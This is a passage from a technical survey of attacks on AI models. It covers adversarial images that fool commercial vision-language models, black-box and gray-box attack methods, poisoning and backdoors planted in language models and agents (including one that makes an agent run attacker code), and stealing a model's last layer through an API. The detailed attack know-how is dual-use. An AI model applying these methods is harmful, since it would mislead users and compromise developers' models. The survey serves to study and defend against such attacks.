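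In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a product whose attackers need a change that nobody can detect. This case comes closer than the stop sign, because the user and the model receive the same file, so the attacker can't just swap in another picture. The match still isn't exact, because users rarely have the original to compare with. The altered photo only has to pass for a normal one, and a false story can spread even if some people recognize it as false.

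The second condition was often hard to meet. Even perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 could leave visible patterns, especially in high-resolution pictures. Pictures containing text were harder still, probably because the models read text well. For the medicine boxes, the attack needed a budget of 32/255, about an eighth of the brightness range. In screenshots of news articles, altering only the photo failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked unless the user asked what the article said.

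Long answers could also give the attack away. Zhang and colleagues altered a photo of the painkiller Tylenol so that it would be read as Roaccutane. Grok warned that the drug could harm an unborn baby, then explained the dangers of Roaccutane, which the user hadn't shown it. When asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the false warning without the explanation.

The percentages in the table measure only the first condition. Finding out how many users would accept both the picture and the answer would take an experiment with human participants, like those by Elsayed and colleagues or Veerabadran and colleagues.

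### When transfer works

Zhang and colleagues' success is surprising because two groups had reported in 2024 that pictures built to jailbreak one vision-language model almost never worked on another. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain the 2024 results by where an attack acts. Some attacks change the input, such as pixels or words, which every model receives in the same form. Others change a representation, the numbers inside one model, which another model may use differently.

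Suppose two networks, A and B, score pictures by brightness alone but also keep track of roundness. Network A stores brightness as its first internal number and roundness as its second, and network B stores them in reverse order. Both give every picture the same score, so any change to a picture affects both scores equally. But adding 5 to the first internal number in each network raises only A's score.

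Gupta and colleagues prove a general version. Let φ(x) be the first network's H internal numbers and w the weights that turn them into an output. For any invertible matrix Q, a second network can compute the same output from different internal numbers:

f(x) = w · φ(x)  and  f̃(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x)

Adding δ to the internal numbers changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation or reflection and δ is the most damaging change of its length for the first network, the second effect divided by the first is the cosine of a random angle. This ratio averages 0 and has a typical size of about √(2/(πH)), where H is the number of internal numbers. With 1,000 internal numbers, the effect on the second network is typically about 2.5% as large as the effect on the first, and half the time it has the opposite sign.

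Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments support the same conclusion. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. Perturbations of the picture worked about as well on a new classifier as on the ones they were built for, while perturbations of an internal layer usually worked much less well on a new classifier. In language models, attacks on representations rarely transferred between separately developed models, but they did transfer between versions of one model that had received different extra training. The representations of those versions had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for the separate models.

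On this account, one might expect jailbreak pictures to transfer between models, because a picture is an input. Gupta and colleagues reply that the real input of a vision-language model is text, and that each model's projector turns pictures into numbers that have little meaning in other models. But Zhang and colleagues' pictures did transfer, even though they also pass through a projector.

The likely explanation is that the two kinds of picture have to affect different parts of the model. Zhang and colleagues' pictures only have to make the encoder mistake one thing for another. Separately developed encoders largely identify the same things in a picture, and each projector is trained to pass that information to its own language model. A jailbreak picture has to make the language model break its rules, which may depend on the exact numbers the projector produces. Zhang and colleagues give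 a similar explanation and offer some visual evidence. When they started from random noise and moved its embedding toward the text "Elon Musk is smoking", the result contained a figure resembling Musk with a cigarette and legible pieces of the words. Other models can also recognize features like these in a perturbation.

When Gupta and colleagues attacked the projector's output, the attacks did transfer between vision-language models, even though they had found that no two models represented pictures similarly at that point. They suggest that the attacks transferred because the language models that receive the projectors' output are similar enough. If so, comparing how two models represent ordinary pictures may not reliably predict whether an attack will transfer between them.

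### Overfitting to the surrogate

Attacks on the input can also be too specific to the surrogate. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them on 1,000 photographs with a budget of 16/255, mostly using ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the surrogate. Ten plain gradient steps fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, but they fooled ViT, a vision transformer with a very different design, only 7.5% of the time. A single FGSM step fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but fooled ViT 11.9% of the time. The ten steps evidently transferred less well because they exploited peculiarities of ResNet-50.

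Attackers have several ways to reduce this overfitting. One is momentum, which combines each new gradient with the earlier ones:

gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓJ/‖∇ₓJ‖₁

The attack then steps in the direction of the signs of gₜ₊₁. Directions that recur across steps build up, while those that appear at only one step fade. Momentum raised the success rate on ViT to 14.5%, and attacking four convolutional networks at once raised it to 32.2%. Attacks can also target a network's middle layers, because different networks are more likely to share features there than to share final scores.

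Transforming the picture before calculating each gradient often helped more. The review reports untargeted and targeted results for five such methods, all with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| What the attack does before each gradient | VGG-16, any wrong label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixes in copies in other visual styles | 90.2% | 14.9% | 56.7% | 3.4% |
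| Shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| Warps the picture | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| Learns which transformations to combine | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
| Combines transformations with random perturbations | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |

The targeted attacks succeeded less often than the untargeted ones, even though they had 300 steps instead of 10. The untargeted figures probably include some mistakes the networks would have made anyway. Every untargeted attack in the review had a recorded success rate of at least 38% against a network trained on adversarial examples, including attacks that hardly transferred to anything else. Almost all of the targeted attacks reached the chosen label on that network less than 1% of the time.

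Zhang and colleagues saw slight signs of the same overfitting. Most of the improvement in targeted success came in the first 10,000 steps, and success on Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly after that. With half the review's budget, they still reached 22% to 54% success on unknown commercial models, which is high compared with the results in the table. The comparison is rough because they used far more steps and a different kind of surrogate, and because choosing among ten famous people is a different task from choosing among 1,000 classes.

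### Estimating a gradient from queries

An attacker who can send enough queries doesn't need transfer. If the target returns the probability P(x) of the chosen label, the attacker can raise and lower one pixel value slightly and compare the results:

slope for pixel value i ≈ [P(x + heᵢ) − P(x − heᵢ)]/(2h)

Here h is a small number, and eᵢ is 1 for that pixel value and 0 for all the others. Each slope takes two queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *ZOO* that a color picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. An attack may need hundreds of gradients. They therefore updated a few pixel values at a time, starting with the important ones.

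Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. They added random noise uᵢ to the picture, subtracted the same noise, and compared the two probabilities:

gradient ≈ (1/(2nσ)) Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

The sum runs over n random patterns, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A pattern gets a positive weight if adding it makes the chosen label more likely than subtracting it does, and a negative weight if the reverse is true. The sum therefore points roughly in the direction that raises the label's probability. Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 noisy pictures per estimate and fed the result into projected gradient descent, which can make progress with a rough gradient as long as the errors don't all point the same way.

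This method doesn't work if the model returns only its top label, because the chosen label won't be on top at the start. In that case, the researchers began with a picture of the chosen class and gradually changed it toward the original picture, keeping the chosen label on top. When the model gave no probabilities, they sent it many slightly noisy copies of the picture and used the chosen label's average rank in place of its probability.

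They tested all three versions on Inception v3, with random target labels and a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. The last column uses the price of the image service Clarifai at the time, $2.40 per 1,000 queries, and ignores its free queries.

| What the target returns | Success | Median queries | Cost per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
| The top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
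| The top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,480 |

With a perturbation limit of 0.1, they also made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service, label a photo of skiers "dog". The service was harder to attack because it returned a varying number of labels, with scores that weren't probabilities.

Newer methods need far fewer queries, but a chatbot is still an awkward target because it answers in sentences that can vary between attempts and usually gives no probabilities. Transfer avoids these problems, but the attacker can't be sure it will work. Ilyas and colleagues note that an earlier transfer attack on Clarifai, which used several surrogates and no queries, reached the chosen label only 18% of the time. An attacker can also combine the two approaches by building a picture by transfer and checking it with a few queries.

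### Public parts in closed products

A closed product may contain parts that aren't secret. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, call attackers "gray-box" if they know some of a system, such as its vision encoder, but not the rest. They consider this kind of attacker especially relevant to models that handle pictures or sound, because developers often combine reusable or open-source parts with their own.

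Suppose a company takes a public vision encoder v and adds a secret projector M and a secret language model L. The product's answer to a question q about a picture x is

L(M(v(x)), q)

If an attacker finds a picture x′ with v(x′) = v(t), then M and L receive the same input as they would for the target picture t, so the product treats x′ as if the user had uploaded t, whatever its secret weights are. In practice, the attacker can only bring the two embeddings close together, and how close they must be depends on the parts of the product that the attacker can't see.

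Zini and colleagues tested this kind of attack on four open models, using only the vision encoder, which holds 1.6% to 18% of the weights, depending on the model. This takes much less computation than attacking through the whole model. On Qwen2.5-VL, it took about 100 seconds per picture, while an attack through the whole model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The 72-billion-parameter version has the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter version, so an attacker could prepare pictures for the large model without a computer that can run it.

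The test paired 1,000 photographs with random targets, so the attack might have to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. With a budget of 0.05, Phi-3.5-Vision described the target in 2.0% of cases and Granite-Vision in 41.2%, and the other two models fell in between. Larger budgets raised the best result only to 47.1%. Untargeted success was between 93.0% and 99.8% at the smallest budget. These untargeted rates may be somewhat high, because another language model judged whether the descriptions of the original and altered pictures differed in meaning, and two accurate descriptions of the same picture can also differ.

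Targeted attacks succeed much less often than untargeted ones even when the attacker has the exact encoder, so imperfect transfer between encoders can't fully explain the gap. Part of the reason here may be that the attack took only 50 steps, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 15,000. The 2.0% for Phi also shows that having the encoder doesn't guarantee control over the answer.

Zini and colleagues didn't test any closed products, and Zhang and colleagues didn't know which encoders their closed targets used. If one of those targets contains one of the CLIP encoders that Zhang and colleagues attacked, they had partial white-box access to it without knowing. Jain and colleagues class 36 of 65 studies as black-box and only 4 as gray-box, but those counts reflect what the researchers knew about their targets, so some of the 36 may have used a surrogate that shares a part with the target.

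## What an attacker gains from seeing or changing the training data

An attacker without a model's weights may still have its training data, since many models learn from public photo collections or web pages that anyone can download. Having this data helps the attacker build a better surrogate. Some attackers can also change the data, for example by publishing web pages that a company later collects for training. This lets them plant a weakness that the model wouldn't otherwise have.

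### Digits split into two halves

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues tested how much transfer depends on the training images. They split the 60,000 training digits of MNIST into two halves. They trained two small networks of different shapes on the first half, and a third, with the same shape as one of these, on the second half. They then searched for the smallest changes to separate test digits that made each network misclassify them, and gave the altered digits to the other two networks.

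Perturbations built for one network fooled the network with a different architecture trained on the same half of the data 26.2% of the time, and the network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. Increasing the distortion from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised these rates to 98% and 43%. The table gives the error rates for every pairing in both directions.

| What the two networks shared | Small perturbations | Enlarged perturbations |
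|---|---|---|
| Training images, but not shape | 26.2% and 6.25% | 98% and 96% |
| Shape, but not training images | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Neither | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |
| Random noise of the same size, for comparison | 2.2% to 2.6% | 2.6% to 2.8% |

The noise had almost no effect, since the networks already misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits. With enlarged perturbations, having the target's training images helped the attacker far more than knowing its architecture. With small perturbations, the advantage is doubtful, because one of the two pairings with shared images produced an error rate of only 6.25%, lower than some pairings without them. Differences of a few percentage points are inconclusive with only three networks and a single split of the data.

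Enlarging a perturbation doesn't change its direction, so even the small perturbations must have pointed partly in directions that cause mistakes in networks trained on entirely different digit images.

### A network that learned from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that different networks make the same mistakes because they learn the same patterns from the data. Some patterns in photographs predict the class well, but people don't notice them and a tiny perturbation can reverse them. Networks use these patterns because ordinary training favors anything that lowers the loss, and a faint texture can do that as well as a tail or a pair of ears.

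The paper defines such patterns for a task with two classes, where the label y is 1 or −1. A feature f turns an image into a number, with an average of zero over all images.

useful: the average of y · f(x) is above zero
robust: the average of the lowest y · f(x + r), over all allowed r, is still above zero

Suppose y · f(x) averages 0.3 on ordinary images, and an allowed perturbation can shift f by 0.5 in either direction. The feature is useful on ordinary images, but it is not robust, because in the worst case the average drops to −0.2 and the feature points to the wrong class.

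To find out whether attacks exploit features of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples with the "wrong" labels:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image x, they chose a target class t and ran a targeted attack on the network with a small budget.
3. They gave the altered image the label t. A photo of a cat that the network now classified as "dog" went into the new collection as a dog, although a person would still see a cat.
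4. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and labels, then tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels.

The budget was an L₂ norm of 0.5, or about two brightness levels out of 255 per value if spread evenly over the image. In one version of the experiment, the researchers picked each target class at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule that gave all images of one class the same new label. They repeated both versions on a reduced form of ImageNet.

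| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from the reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the perturbations had exploited only peculiarities of the first network, the new network would have learned patterns that don't help with ordinary photographs, and it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

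In the version with random targets, though, at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy could still come from robust features, according to Goh's (2019) calculation in *Robust Feature Leakage*. This is possible because a perturbation can also shift a robust feature slightly toward the target. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature f(x) that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a budget that can move it by 0.1. The random labels y are unrelated to this feature, so y · f(x) averages zero before the attack. Afterward it averages 0.1, a correlation that a new network could learn from.

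Fixed targets rule out this explanation. If every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat", y · f(x) starts at −1 and the attack can raise it only to −0.9. A network that relied on this feature would get ordinary test images wrong. The 43.7% accuracy is therefore the stronger evidence, although it is lower.

Two reruns support the result, although the figure for fixed targets varies. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) got 33.2% with fixed targets under an L₂ budget and 23.7% under an L∞ budget.

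Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples come at least partly from real but fragile patterns in the data. They explain transfer between networks by arguing that networks that learn from similar data will pick up similar fragile patterns. To check this, they trained networks of five designs on the altered images with fixed targets. The designs that learned most from those images were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

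### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran wrote one of several replies that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019. He built adversarial examples that fool one network f and leave others alone. He trained ten more networks of the same design, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting points, and searched for an image that made this sum small:

loss of f for the target t + average loss of f₁ to f₁₀ for the true label y

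The first term pushes f toward the wrong answer. The second pushes the other networks to keep giving the right answer, which penalizes any pattern that all the networks use. Nakkiran then tested the results on newly trained networks and repeated the experiment with fixed targets, using the next class on the list as the target for each class.

| L∞ perturbations | Fooled f | Fooled a newly trained network | Network trained on them: true label | Network trained on them: next label on the list |
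|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's method | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled f almost every time but hardly ever transferred, and a new network trained on the perturbed images learned nothing useful from the perturbations. It learned from the visible contents of the images instead. It was trained on cats labeled "deer", so it classified ordinary cats as deer, which is why its accuracy was 2.5%, below chance.

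Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to exploit. The images were all black or all white, with a little noise in the pixels and wrong labels on 10% of them. On a scale where black and white are 2 apart, a simple classifier can solve this task and withstand any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel could then flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so this weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

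Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They had argued that fixing the bugs won't be enough as long as networks also learn fragile patterns. They said they never meant that adversarial examples can't be bugs, or that the examples come purely from the dataset. They added that Nakkiran's perturbations support their account of transfer, since removing the shared patterns also stopped the examples from transferring.

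Eric Wallace, in another reply, suggested that the new network might be copying the first one through its answers. He showed that networks can also learn from ordinary images that an earlier network mislabeled. For example, a mediocre network might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A new network trained on such mistakes would learn the same association, which helps it recognize real frogs. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this is their own explanation in different words. The first network's mistakes can teach something useful only if they reflect patterns that also occur in correctly labeled images.

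Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks rely on each weakness. They gave every successful adversarial example to four more networks that differed from the target only in their random starting points, and measured how much the perturbation changed the networks' average output. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation exploits a quirk of the target, and a score of 1 means that it changes the other networks' output as much as replacing one real photograph with another would, say a cat with a dog. On CIFAR-10, 39.6% of the examples scored below 0.1 with a budget of 3/255, 14.5% with 5/255, and 0.2% with 8/255.

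So small perturbations often exploit quirks, while larger ones mostly exploit shared patterns. This fits the 2013 experiments on digits, in which the smallest perturbations transferred poorly and the enlarged ones transferred well.

Researchers disagree more about whether removing the fragile patterns would make networks robust. Ilyas and colleagues made a second collection of images that kept mainly the features used by a network trained on attacks, and ordinary training on it gave a network some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' rerun, such a network had 42.2% accuracy against attacks of size 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 its accuracy fell to 2.0%, while a network trained directly on attacks kept 61.6%. According to Crawford and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) takes this kind of gap as a sign that robust features alone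 aren't enough. Crawford and colleagues suggest instead that the collection still contained fragile patterns, since most of the successful attacks at 8/255 exploited them.

### What the data is worth to someone who can only read it

An attacker without the weights can train a surrogate on the target's training data, and the surrogate will probably learn many of the same fragile patterns. The attacker doesn't have to guess the target's design correctly, as the 98% and 96% results in the digit experiment show.

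An attacker can also succeed with other data from the same source. Adversarial examples made for one network still fooled another trained on entirely separate digits 22% to 50% of the time when the perturbations were enlarged, and the attackers whose photographs misled commercial AI models in 2026 had no access to those companies' training data. Having the original data makes success more likely but reveals nothing about the quirks of a particular target, which depend partly on its random starting point. An attacker still needs the weights or many queries to exploit those quirks.

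### What changes when the attacker can write

Poisoning is an attack that changes the data a model learns from. Nakkiran pointed out that the experiment with wrong labels already contains such an attack. An attacker could alter every training photo of a bird so that it carries the fragile patterns of a cat, but leave the label "bird" in place. A network trained on these photos learns that the patterns mean "bird", and then calls real cats birds because they have the same patterns. An attacker who shifted every class this way could make the network give the shifted label for 43.7% of ordinary test images, a figure Nakkiran derived from the published results. The training images would look normal and have correct labels, but the attacker would have to alter all of them.

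An attacker who can add to the training data can plant a backdoor, usually with relatively few examples that connect a trigger, such as a rare phrase, with a chosen output. The trained model behaves normally unless the input contains the trigger, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on more text. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, with three repeats of each setting. Standard runs used about 20 tokens (words or parts of words)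 of text per weight, and some runs used half or double that amount.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets), then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues put 100, 250 or 500 such documents at random places in the training data.

To measure success, they had the models continue 300 ordinary texts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results:

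perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability of each token. A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as picks from 50 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised perplexity by more than 50.

With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

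The same rule held for fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a finished language model. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on the behavior being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to plant a backdoor while fine-tuning an agent, a model that can operate other software. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common only at about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent tended to misbehave without the trigger too, which would reveal the attack.

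General damage to a model does depend on the share of poisoned data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text without planting a trigger and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law:

increase ≈ C · εᵃ

Here ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. If a were 1, doubling the clean text would halve the damage from a fixed number of poisoned documents. Backdoors don't fade in this way, probably because clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to teach the model a different response.

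Getting the 250 documents into a training set is harder than writing them. Anthropic notes that access was already the main obstacle for attackers, since anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could add more poisoned text by making the page longer. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one public training collection. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German. They didn't test whether their backdoors survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

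A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), a team that included several Anthropic researchers, tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into agents using only clean data. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice. With the more effective of two triggers, it survived the clean training in all three sizes. Given 32 attempts at each test request, the smallest model produced the malicious command at least once for 13.1% of requests, the middle one for 51.9% and the largest for 92.7%.

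Allowing 32 attempts makes these rates look high. A command with an 8% chance of appearing on each independent attempt would appear at least once in 32 attempts 93% of the time. The poison also contained about 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. But all three models trained on the same amount of text, so the increase shows that larger models were easier to poison. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when only 0.0005% of the training data was poisoned.

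### Whether a triggered input is an adversarial example

A trigger is a small change to an input that produces an output the attacker chose, much like the perturbation that turned photographs into "ostriches". The difference is in what the attacker can adjust:

adversarial perturbation: f is fixed, and the attacker looks for an r that makes f(x + r) = t
backdoor: r is fixed, and the attacker changes the training data so that f(x + r) = t for most x, while f(x) stays the same

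Under the broad definition, the only requirement is that an attacker built the input to cause a mistake, so a web page counts if an attacker plants the trigger on it for an agent to read. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, many ordinary adversarial examples work because the network applies a pattern it learned from its data. A poisoned model also does what its training data taught it, so its response to the trigger would then be a mistake in the same sense.

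A better argument against the label is that the two weaknesses behave differently. Fragile patterns already occur in the data, help models classify ordinary images, and affect many models at once. A trigger has no effect on a model without the backdoor, and Hu and colleagues' unpoisoned models never produced the malicious command. Repairing the two weaknesses also affects accuracy differently. In Crawford and colleagues' tests, training on attacks reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 94.1% to 87.8%. A backdoor contributes nothing to normal performance, so a developer who found it could in principle remove it without reducing accuracy.

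In their taxonomy for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning and evasion as separate types of integrity attack. They write that a backdoor attacker must control the training data to plant the weakness and the test data to insert the trigger, while an evasion attacker needs to control only the test data.

Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger doesn't fit this account. It was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear on Anthropic's computers without the attacker's help. An employee who asked the agent to tidy a folder with such a path would set off the backdoor with an ordinary request. The attack works, but the request isn't an adversarial example even under the broad definition, because nobody built it to cause a mistake.

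| Input | Did the attacker change the training data? | Did the attacker build the input? | Adversarial example under the broad definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photo altered to fool an ordinary network | No | Yes | Yes |
| A web page with a planted trigger phrase | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An employee's request that happens to contain the trigger | Yes | No | No |
| An ordinary cat photo given to Nakkiran's poisoned network | Yes | No | No |

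The person who uses a trigger doesn't have to be the one who planted it. Someone who discovered a trigger phrase by accident could put it on a web page and attack the model without having changed its training data. That page would also be an adversarial example, and its author would need only the control over inputs that NIST associates with evasion.

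## Recovering a layer of a commercial language model (2024)

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI language models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They used only the company's API, the paid interface through which customers' programs send text to a model and get answers back. They wanted to learn the models' weights, which makes this an extraction attack. The attackers in the earlier cases were trying to make models give wrong answers.

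### How the last layer gives itself away

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position, the earlier layers turn the prompt p into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state g(p). The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get one logit per token:

z = W · g(p)

The hidden size h is much smaller than the vocabulary. For example, the largest of Meta's first LLaMA models has a hidden size of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so 8,192 numbers determine all 32,000 logits.

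Suppose a model has a vocabulary of four tokens, and three random prompts give these logits:

(1, 2, 3, −1)
(3, 1, 4, 2)
(2, −1, 1, 3)

The third list is the second minus the first. If the hidden size were 3 or 4, lists from random prompts would almost never be related this way, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden size is 2. In mathematical terms, the three lists have rank 2.

The attacker can also use the first two lists as the columns of a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). With this matrix, the attacker can predict logits they haven't seen. If a new prompt gives the first two tokens logits of 4 and 3, the hidden state must be (1, 1) in these coordinates, so the other two logits must be 7 and 1.

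The recovered matrix may still differ from the model's real one. A matrix with rows (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 7) and (−1, 1) gives exactly the same logits if the hidden states change to match. In general, the attacker recovers W · G, where G is an unknown change of coordinates, an invertible h × h matrix. Carlini and colleagues prove that for transformers, the design that most language models use, no number of queries of this kind can reveal W itself.

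Real logits contain rounding errors, so no list is an exact combination of the others. The attack therefore uses singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions in which the lists extend and the size of each, called its singular value. For the three lists above, the singular values are 6.7, 3.9 and 0. Rounding errors would make the last one tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the largest drop between consecutive values. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models and found the hidden size to within 1 for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

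### Measuring logits through the API

OpenAI's API returned the logarithms of the probabilities of the five most likely tokens, not the logits. It also let customers add a number of their choice, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. Customers use logit bias to make a model favor or avoid certain words.

An attacker can use it to push any token into the top five and compare it with a reference token R:

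zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

B is the bias added to token i, and yᵢ and y_R are the log-probabilities that the API returns. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same amount from every logit, so that amount cancels out in the difference between yᵢ and y_R. In the first list above, the third token has the highest logit, 3. Adding a bias of 10 to the fourth token raises its logit from −1 to 9, which makes its log-probability 6 higher than the third token's. Subtracting the bias from 6 gives −4, the true gap between the two logits.

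Each query measures four tokens this way. Finding the hidden size h takes slightly more than h prompts and the logits of slightly more than h tokens, but recovering the full matrix requires the logits of the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
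| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI, which had approved the experiment, confirmed that all five sizes were correct. At its request, the researchers kept the sizes of the two gpt-3.5-turbo models secret. They recovered the matrices of only ada and babbage. With the best choice of G, these matched the real weights almost exactly. The researchers then deleted the data.

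The rest of each model stayed unknown. In the largest LLaMA model, the last layer has about 262 million of the 65 billion weights, or 0.4%. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the earlier layers, which aren't linear, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. But the hidden size gives a hint about a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

The unknown change of coordinates G leaves about a million numbers undetermined for ada. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows how to remove roughly half of this uncertainty. Many models rescale their hidden states to lie on a sphere, which G stretches into an ellipsoid. An attacker who fits the ellipsoid and undoes the stretching is left with only an unknown rotation or reflection. The paper also reports that the shape of the recovered hidden states can reveal a narrow layer just beneath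 the last one.

### Closing the leak

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The researchers suggested, among other measures, forbidding logit bias and log-probabilities in the same query. This makes the attack about ten times more expensive but doesn't stop it, because the attacker can still raise a token's bias until the model picks that token. The bias needed equals the gap between the token's logit and the highest logit. The best version of this search takes 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 for the attack on OpenAI's models.

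Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* that major models no longer accept the particular queries used in the 2024 attack. They propose adding noise to the logits as a further defence. Fresh noise on every query doesn't work well, because an attacker can send the same prompt about 40 times and average the results. Adding the same noise to every prompt's logits also fails, because it raises the rank by at most one. Boyle and colleagues instead calculate the noise from the hidden state and a secret key, so it differs between prompts but stays the same when a prompt is repeated.

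Noise can also change which token ranks first. To limit this, the defense first stretches the logits without changing their order. On Mistral-7B, an open model, the combination prevented every attack tested from recovering the hidden size and lowered the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, from 57.78% to 56.55%. Noise without the stretching lowered it to between 44.75% and 55.28%. The probabilities changed much more, with about half of the total probability moving to different tokens on average, which is a serious drawback for customers who want the probabilities as well as the text.

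The defence hasn't been tested against attackers on a live service. This is common, according to *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language-model services. It found that researchers test defences on live services less than half as often as they test attacks.

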